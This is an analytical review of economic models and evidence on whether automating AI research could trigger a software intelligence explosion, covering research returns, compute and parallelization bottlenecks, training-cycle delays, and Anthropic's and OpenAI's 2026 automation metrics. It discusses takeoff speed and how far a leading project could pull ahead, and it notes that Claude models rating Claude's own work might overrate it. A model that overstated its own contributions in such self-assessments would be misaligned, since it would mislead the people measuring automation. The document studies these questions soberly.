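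Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure of research input, not used by Chan and colleagues, that combines OpenAI's staff with its spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending about 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill give compute two-thirds of the weight, which means total input doubled about 1.66 times a year. Software quality doubled about 1.59 times a year, so r is 0.96. The true figure may be higher, because this measure ignores the outside research that OpenAI learned from, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did. Ho and Whitfill also show that if research output depends on compute in this way and compute stays fixed, all their estimates must be divided by three, which puts them all below 1.

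Computer chess has better data than any of these fields, because the ratings of chess programs give a long record of progress instead of a single average. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that such frequent measurements are rare in software research. For chess, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r at 0.83 in 2024, and Tadepalli gives a range of 0.53 to 1.12 around that figure. The central estimate is below the explosion threshold, but it does not refute the 2026 calculation, because chess programs are very different from language models.

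### The diminishing-returns objection

A common objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion is that research gets harder as it goes on. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are warier and live deeper. Drug companies won over forty approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that automated researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems left to solve and not from who works on them.

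His main example for computing comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Thorstad recounts that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, but companies kept up the pace with enormous increases in money and labour.

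The standard reply is that r already accounts for diminishing returns through β. Chan and colleagues use a β of 1.01, so in their calculation, with a fixed research team, the growth rate of software quality would halve each time quality doubled. Thorstad himself acknowledges that many models of explosive growth build in diminishing returns. Explosive growth then depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of making further improvements.

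In the 2026 calculation, software is 512 times better after nine doublings, and holding progress at its original percentage rate would then take about 90 times as many researchers. The better software provides the equivalent of 512 times as many, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.73, holding the rate steady would take about 5,000 times as many researchers, so progress slows down.

The semiconductor record gives a high r. Chip density doubled every two years, or more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is just over four doublings, so r is about 5. Bloom and his co-authors measure effort in spending, which includes equipment, and r for labour alone would be lower. Still, r can be well above 1 even in a textbook case of diminishing returns. People did the research, and denser chips did not automatically produce more engineers, so semiconductor progress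 did not explode.

So the reply succeeds against the claim that diminishing returns are enough to stop an explosion. Thorstad is right that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement. But the research workforce would also compound over those cycles, and he doesn't show whether the decline or the workforce would grow faster.

The reply is much less successful against another part of Thorstad's case, that growth has to be sustained. He criticises Chalmers for defending the proportionality thesis with one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He also points to world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues fitted the population trend with an equation that reached infinity in 2026. The equation described past growth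 well, but birth rates changed.

Ho and Whitfill's estimates have a similar weakness, because they come from a period in which people did nearly all the research and they assume a constant β. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computing has physical limits, and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. For their tenfold acceleration, r has to stay high enough while software improves about 370-fold. Thorstad disputes a far stronger claim, that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond what is already known. Neither side has evidence on whether a 370-fold improvement counts as going only a little beyond current knowledge.

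Thorstad separately objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities engineers improve, which bears on the step E = kA. He reports that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on leading chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

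This doesn't affect the case in which better software only allows more copies of the same AI to run, but it could be decisive if progress comes mainly from cleverer systems. Suppose effective labour rises as A^c instead of in proportion to A. Acceleration then requires cλ to exceed β, which with Chan and colleagues' exponents means c has to be above 0.72. There is no explosion if each doubling of software quality adds less than about 65 percent to effective labour.

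The chess evidence can't show whether c is that low. Every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. No one has a comparable scale for the work of an AI researcher.

### Two returns, of which the smaller one counts

In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli objects to measuring research labour as a single quantity, because this would imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much output a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

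The model keeps the number of human researchers and the amount of compute for running AI fixed. The tasks are complements, so more output on one only partly makes up for too little on another. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which is lower when inputs are harder to replace with one another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61.

Efficiency gains alone eventually stop raising research output because people become the bottleneck. Even with unlimited compute, total output rises only about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 35-fold if it can do three-quarters. Thorstad similarly argues that if only nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can be made faster, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast.

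Capability gains alone fail for a different reason. When AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, the lab has to spread the same compute across more work. The number of automated researchers doesn't grow, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

An explosion therefore has two conditions, each with its own measure of returns:

- Efficiency returns, λη/β, must be above 1. Here η is the percentage rise in efficiency when A rises by one percent.
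- Capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β), must also be above 1. Here μ is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks when A rises by one percent.

In the long run, only the smaller of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up. Tadepalli defines an explosion as acceleration that continues indefinitely with compute and human labour fixed.

The estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07, based on AI becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold. The estimate for capability returns is 3.45. Tadepalli starts from METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. He infers from the spread of lengths among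 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

That inference treats METR's tasks as a fair sample of AI research and assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Real research surely doesn't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation leaves room for error. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for the spread of task lengths, a doubling automates about 30 percent of the remaining work, and capability returns would still be about 1.4 if nothing else changed.

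To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56 percent of the draws and capability returns in 85 percent, but both were above 1 in only 49 percent. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of the draws. Tadepalli says that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, and the ranges are too rough for it to be one.

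The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and all the other inputs together account for 24 percent. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten. The inputs also cover different periods, since the main efficiency estimate runs from April 2024 to November 2025, while the growth in staff goes back to late 2022.

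Tadepalli's model always leaves some work for people, whereas Chan and colleagues assume that full automation has already happened. Once AI can do every task, people are no longer a bottleneck and only the efficiency condition matters, which is then the same as r > 1. But Tadepalli gives most weight to the compute needed to run AI, while Ho and Whitfill use the compute needed to train it. The compute needed to run AI is the better measure here because it determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can support. Chan and colleagues list the use of training efficiency among the weaknesses of existing estimates.

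An r of 1.07 is above the threshold, but it would not produce a fast takeoff like the one in their calculation. With β still at 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress would take about seven years to become ten times faster. Software would have to improve around a hundred trillion-fold in that time, and it is likely to reach physical limits first. Tadepalli's 49 percent includes many draws like this, in which progress accelerates so slowly that "explosion" is misleading. Judging by the published median and interval, the smaller return would reach Chan and colleagues' 1.39 in only about a fifth of the draws.

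## Limits on software-only progress: experiments that need compute and cycles that take time

The growth law treats research effort as labour alone. But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and under the software-only premise, hardware stays roughly fixed while the number of automated researchers may grow a thousandfold or more. Progress can keep accelerating only if the extra researchers can make up for the shortage of computing power for experiments.

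### More researchers on the same chips

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu replace the labour term in the growth law with research effort F, which combines research compute K with research labour L, human or automated:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 was instead the elasticity between research tasks.

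Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and compute stays fixed at 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to F = 2/(1 + 1/L), which stays below 2 however large L becomes. If σ is 2, it becomes F = (0.5 + 0.5√L)², which grows without limit as L grows.

| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
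| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

If σ is above 1, compute doesn't stop the loop, but an explosion still requires r to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1−γ), where γ is compute's weight. This threshold is 2 with equal weights and 3 if compute gets two-thirds of the weight, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three for the case of fixed compute.

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

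The ceiling can still be very high. With equal weights, it is 2 if σ is 0.5 but 512 if σ is 0.9. At σ = 0.9, a millionfold increase in labour would raise research effort almost 90-fold, making progress about nine times faster even if λ were only 0.5. Progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find. An elasticity slightly below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration but still allows a burst in which years of progress take months.

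### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies bought. A company that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and the size of the increase shows how easily one can replace the other. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company then uses four times as much compute per researcher, σ is 2.

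Their data consist of 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company. They took headcounts from a business database and chip prices from rental rates. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. On these data σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that researchers could easily make up for scarce compute.

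Whitfill and Wu also tried a second version, which counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment must be close in size to the largest models of the day, so the number of experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train those models. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

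The two answers differ because the price of compute and the price of a near-frontier experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But experiments of near-frontier size became more expensive because the largest training runs grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers could not do without such experiments.

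A lab with a fixed stock of chips would at least stop making its training runs larger, so its experiments wouldn't have to grow either, but it still couldn't run more of them. Better algorithms don't help in this version, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for full training runs by the same factor. The number of researchers would keep rising while the number of experiments stayed the same.

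Learning more from smaller experiments would loosen this limit. If a lab can trust results from runs a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed, and a fixed advantage doesn't change the condition for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs, they could keep increasing the number of experiments without adding chips.

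Both estimates are open to doubt. If the first version were right, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. The first estimate also falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe all their robustness checks as giving similar results, but 2.58 is above the critical threshold of 1 and 0.89 is below it. With a standard error of 0.10, however, the lower estimate is also consistent with a value of 1.

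The second estimate depends on a bolder assumption, that research compute was a third of training compute for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute and based this ratio on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so the regression can only measure whether companies employed fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of compute, given the size of their training runs. The headcounts also include operations and product staff, and a young company may hire quickly for reasons that have little to do with experiments.

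Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the one-third assumption. A constant error in that ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would. They suggest that labs randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

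### Methods that work best at large scale

The history of AI software gives some support to the idea that experiments must grow with the largest models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, changed the components of a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate savings, including the switch to the transformer itself, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9.

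They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text, at several sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. At the compute typical of notable AI models in 2023, they extrapolate a 352-fold gain from switching to early transformers. Chinchilla scaling, which better balances a model's size with the amount of text it learns from, adds a factor of 3.7. With everything else included, the total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, roughly half the figure Tadepalli quotes from the same research.

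The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation from small experiments. The largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the fitted curves begin at about a millionth of the compute assumed for 2023. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as transformers, so the real gap may be smaller.

Their results also mean that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical series of transformers, each model is trained on more compute than the last, and all of them use a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency rises about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Nobody discovers anything after the first model, so an estimate of r based on the comparison with LSTMs would be too high.

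If the best methods look unimpressive at small scale, a lab that cannot run large tests may fail to recognise them. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing very small models of several sizes and following the trend. They already knew which design had won, which made the search much easier. Still, several small runs at different sizes can reveal more about large models than a single small run can.

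Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how this bias towards large scale could limit a software-only loop. In their example, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing until the lab gets more chips.

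But they also offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Compute was growing quickly, so researchers had reason to look for methods that would use next year's larger machines. They had much less reason to look for methods that needed more compute than anyone would soon have, or to keep improving small models. The record might then reflect researchers' choices about where to look more than the range of methods that could be found, and a lab with fixed hardware could look for other kinds.

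One figure from Cunningham and colleagues supports this. They report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't account for the gain. Better training data may explain part of it, since Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in data. Developers can clearly reach a fixed level of performance much faster, but that may be easier than making a much better model on the same chips.

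A software-only acceleration therefore needs many improvements that work without more hardware. A takeoff in which labs keep adding chips doesn't need them, but it has to wait for factories and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite about 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's AI chips. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes almost two years.

### Rounds that cannot shrink to nothing

Even a lab with plenty of compute has to finish building a better AI system before that system can help with research. Ord starts with equations for an intelligence explosion that leave out this delay, then examines how including it changes the mathematics.

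Suppose the level A grows at a rate f(A). A small step dA then takes time dA/f(A), and adding up the steps from the starting level to infinity gives the time until the curve becomes vertical. Ord's *blow-up condition* is that this total is finite. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1 unit of time, so A reaches infinity at that point. If f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite and the curve never becomes vertical.

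Growth at a rate proportional to A log A is still very fast. A squares at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. It eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at every date. Ord suggests that research could grow this way if each of A researchers contributed in proportion to log A because they learned a little from one another. Among smooth equations, though, such cases form a narrow band between exponential growth and growth with a vertical asymptote.

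When improvement comes in separate rounds, growth is normally faster than exponential but never infinite. If each round adds A² to the current level A, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. With three-month rounds, the last of these arrives after 15 months. The next level would be about ten trillion, but every round adds a finite amount to a finite number, so A never becomes infinite.

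A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many rounds of improvement before some date, so the rounds have to shrink toward zero length fast enough that their total time is finite. Rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one year. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on also approach zero, but their total grows without limit. If the rounds shrink fast enough, the improvement in each one can be small, as long as the total improvement has no ceiling.

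Falling doubling times don't show that rounds are getting shorter. In the three-month example, A doubles more and more quickly because each round contributes more, while the rounds stay the same length. Ord also points out that measurements over a limited range can't establish whether growth would reach an asymptote, because that also depends on what happens beyond that range.

Large training runs can take months, so current methods are far from allowing improvement cycles of near-zero length. Other cycles take from seconds, for changes to the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, to decades, for a new kind of chipmaking machine. Ord expects the very short cycles to run out of improvements quickly. An AI system that keeps rewriting its own tools may improve them a few times, but the model using them stays the same.

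Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats training time as an objection separate from the need for more compute. Ord discusses the possibility that AI might get around this limit by speeding up training. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a lab can train an equally good model in a tenth of the time, but it can't also use the same gain to train a more capable model. Dividing the gain evenly would cut a three-month run to about four weeks and leave roughly a threefold gain for capability. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. Labs could also train an existing model further instead of starting again, but these short rounds help only as long as the old model has room to improve.

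These delays would slow a takeoff by less than one might expect. If a new model arrived every three months and the workforce improved only then, progress would take about 27 months to become ten times faster, using the exponents from the 17-month calculation. If new models arrived every six months, it would take three years.

Ord thinks a plausible path begins with growth at the speed of human research. Growth accelerates as automation shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and later levels off as the systems approach some limit. Years of progress could still happen in months on this path. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, with no change in the shape of the curve.

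Generation time is a much more serious problem for the fastest versions of takeoff. Yudkowsky's foom could happen within weeks or hours, which isn't possible if every important step needs a training run of several months. A takeoff that fast would require systems that can improve themselves substantially between training runs, or a kind of AI that doesn't need such long runs.

### How many researchers can work at once

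The growth law also assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor whether a lab starts with a hundred or a billion. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Taken literally, the law implies that a robot factory with enough engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes. In practice, the engineers would have to identify a change, install it and test it before they knew what to try next.

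The same difficulty applies to experiments. If a project needs ten week-long experiments, and each depends on the result of the last, it takes ten weeks no matter how many researchers work on it. Trying every possibility in advance is seldom practical. With ten possible designs at each stage, there would be ten billion sequences to test, and a lab with fixed hardware couldn't run them all.

Coordination sets another limit, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work and combine their results. Trammell uses the term *parallelization technology* for anything that lets more researchers work productively at once. Examples include accurate simulators, which let engineers test several changes together, and software for managing teams of AI agents. At any moment, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

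Trammell distinguishes three outcomes, which the growth law can represent if the number of researchers a lab can use at once rises as A^p. If p is at least 1, this limit keeps up with the growing workforce and the usual results hold. If p is between 1/r and 1, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If p equals 1/r, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate then stays constant. If p is below 1/r, the growth rate falls.

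With an r of 1.39, p has to exceed 0.72 for progress to accelerate. With Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns, p has to exceed 0.93, so even a slight lag in parallelization would stop the acceleration. Nobody has measured p for AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

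Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and results directly. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in the number that can work together. But copies of one model currently tend to share the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

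The limit constrains AI systems less if they become better researchers than if they only become more numerous. A researcher with better judgement might need only three experiments for a result that used to take ten, which saves time and compute. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ leave this out because they treat all labour as equally good. Better researchers could therefore cause an explosion even if the limit prevents more researchers of the same quality from causing one. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he considers the usual evidence for its timing incomplete.

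A minimum generation time would also limit the gap between competing projects. If every round takes three months and makes AI software four times better, a project one round behind stays behind by a factor of four. If the rounds instead keep getting shorter, a three-month lag covers more and more of them, and the gap widens. Slow training runs are therefore a greater obstacle to a single system pulling far ahead from a small head start than to rapid progress across the whole field.

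Methods that work best at large scale favour projects with more chips, even when the methods leak. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 may have made training very small models only about 20 times more efficient, compared with thousands of times for a typical notable model of 2023. A small rival that copied every method would therefore still miss most of the benefit. The leader would have much less protection from another company with a data centre of similar size.

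## The 2026 calibration of self-improvement against what AI companies report

Most calculations of an intelligence explosion assume a future in which AI does nearly all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. Their rough answer in September 2026 was that it isn't, though it seems to be getting stronger. They had to rely heavily on what AI companies report about themselves.

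### Three links and a threshold

In the model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and progress can keep accelerating without growth in staff or chips only if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1.

The ratio r again links research effort to algorithms. It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, which now includes compute as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year, meaning that the same training result needs a third as much compute as the year before. Staff at leading labs and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the elasticity r is about 1.

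The 2026 calibration links algorithms to capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, tripling the training compute added about seven points. If capability is the exponential of the score, its elasticity with respect to compute is 6.5. The calibration assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in compute would.

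There is no direct estimate of how much capability raises research effort, so the 2026 calibration is based on how strong the effect would have to be. A year of progress in algorithms triples efficiency, which adds about seven points to a model's capability score. To triple efficiency again without more people or chips, those seven points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

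The comparison uses a poll in which Anthropic researchers estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. With this figure, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56.

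A loop of that strength still adds a good deal to progress. If extra staff raise efficiency by 1 percent, the resulting more capable AI eventually adds another 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. But each addition is smaller than the last, so progress would slow if staff and chips stopped growing. The calculation that reached a tenfold pace in 17 months avoided this slowdown by assuming that research labour rises in step with software quality, which is equivalent to setting the last two elasticities so that they multiply to 1.

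### A verdict that other estimates reverse

The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates for the whole process of developing a model, which range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table applies the same formula to those figures and to a hypothetical case in which research inputs grow fivefold a year. Only the threshold in the top row comes from their paper; the other results are calculated with the formula.

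| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in research inputs per year | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Total gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% | 3.2-fold |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 22–23% | 37-fold |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 11% | 5.6-fold |

(The percentages are continuously compounded rates, which is why 15 percent per point comes to 12-fold over 16 points.)

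If efficiency grows tenfold a year and inputs threefold, the reported fourfold gain is enough to make the loop self-sustaining already. If inputs grow fivefold instead, the gain is again too small. The original estimate of threefold efficiency growth is probably too low, because it covers only pretraining, while labs use their staff and chips for every stage of training. Dividing the gains from pretraining alone by the growth of all those inputs understates the return to research.

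OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months, which is the reason to consider faster growth in inputs. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 percent. Cunningham and colleagues kept their figure of threefold annual growth because they thought spending on these agents was still small. If other inputs kept tripling each year, coding agents would have had to reach nearly a quarter of research spending by the end of those six months to bring total growth to a fivefold annual rate. AI companies have published almost nothing about that fraction.

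The 9 percent is also an average across models released over more than a year. If AI made no difference over the first eight points and quadrupled output over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 19 percent per point, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

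But the fourfold figure is probably too high. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, this is 2 to 4 percent per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

A fourfold rise in what staff produce raises research effort less than fourfold, because experiments also need compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has that weight in research, quadrupling its output raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point. That is roughly a fifth of what the loop needs. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates a similar shortfall in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, where he says the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger.

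Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the missing elasticity. A lab can increase its AI workforce by running more copies of a model or by using a more capable one. Existing estimates imply that a gain of one ECI point is worth 15 to 30 percent more copies. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives the effect of one point on total effort. For that effect to reach 15 percent, a lab would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI if a point is worth 30 percent more copies, and all of it if a point is worth 15 percent more. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from two older studies of different tasks. The loop should still get stronger as labs shift spending from people to agents, because each point's effect grows with the share spent on running AI.

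The 6.5 is also uncertain. It measures how much extra compute raised capability, but many of the best algorithms have worked well only at large scale, so better algorithms on fixed hardware may raise it less. If they raise it half as much, the threshold doubles to about 31 percent.

The calculation also combines a productivity gain reported by one company, Anthropic, with a rate of progress measured across the field. If other labs gained less from AI, the field's loop is weaker than 0.56. Whether Anthropic could sustain its own acceleration depends on its own rate of algorithmic progress and growth in research inputs. Anthropic's figures also cover different models, since staff were rating Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

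Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, say in a METR note that the calibration is "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They identify the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link, and they do not rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. The loop was probably below the threshold in mid-2026. The main reason to think so is that a fourfold gain in research effort is hard to believe.

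### How Anthropic and OpenAI measure automated research

The fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 members of Anthropic's research teams polled in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they were asked to compare their output with Mythos Preview to their output without AI, on projects they would have pursued regardless. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

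That caution is reasonable. METR's 2025 trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive, and Anthropic acknowledges METR's evidence that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about how much AI helps now, but it does weaken any estimate that depends on people judging their own speed.

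The companies rely heavily on such judgements. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this conclusion rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees, because the model scored near the maximum on most of the company's autonomy tests.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that doesn't rely on staff estimates of their own productivity. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines AL3 as the level where AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's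 AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. If Claude overrates the work of AI systems, both steps would push the result upward. Anthropic has said it plans to have outside evaluators monitor key metrics.

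A share of 26 percent doesn't imply a large gain in speed. If that 26 percent of the work took no human time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, since supervision takes time. The rapid rise since February may partly come from the cut-off between levels, because many kinds of work could move from AL3 to AL4 after a modest improvement in each.

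OpenAI set a different target, building an "automated research intern", and announced in September that it had done so. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

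By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running its agents for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, read OpenAI's chart as showing about $150 a day in early July. He guessed that use rose sharply when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Both measures track how much AI the staff use, but an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful.

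OpenAI's figures on completed tasks are more informative. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on the economics blog Noahpinion, Naam takes these data to mean that AI can automate only short chunks of the research process.

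That is a fair reading of the first half of 2026, but a weak basis for predicting what comes next. Success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths, and the task data end just as spending on agents began to climb steeply. Counting interventions also gives a one-line correction the same weight as rescuing a failing task. If a researcher spends ten minutes correcting an eight-hour task, AI has still saved nearly all of the labour.

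The harder question is whether AI can choose what to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. It showed AI models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025.

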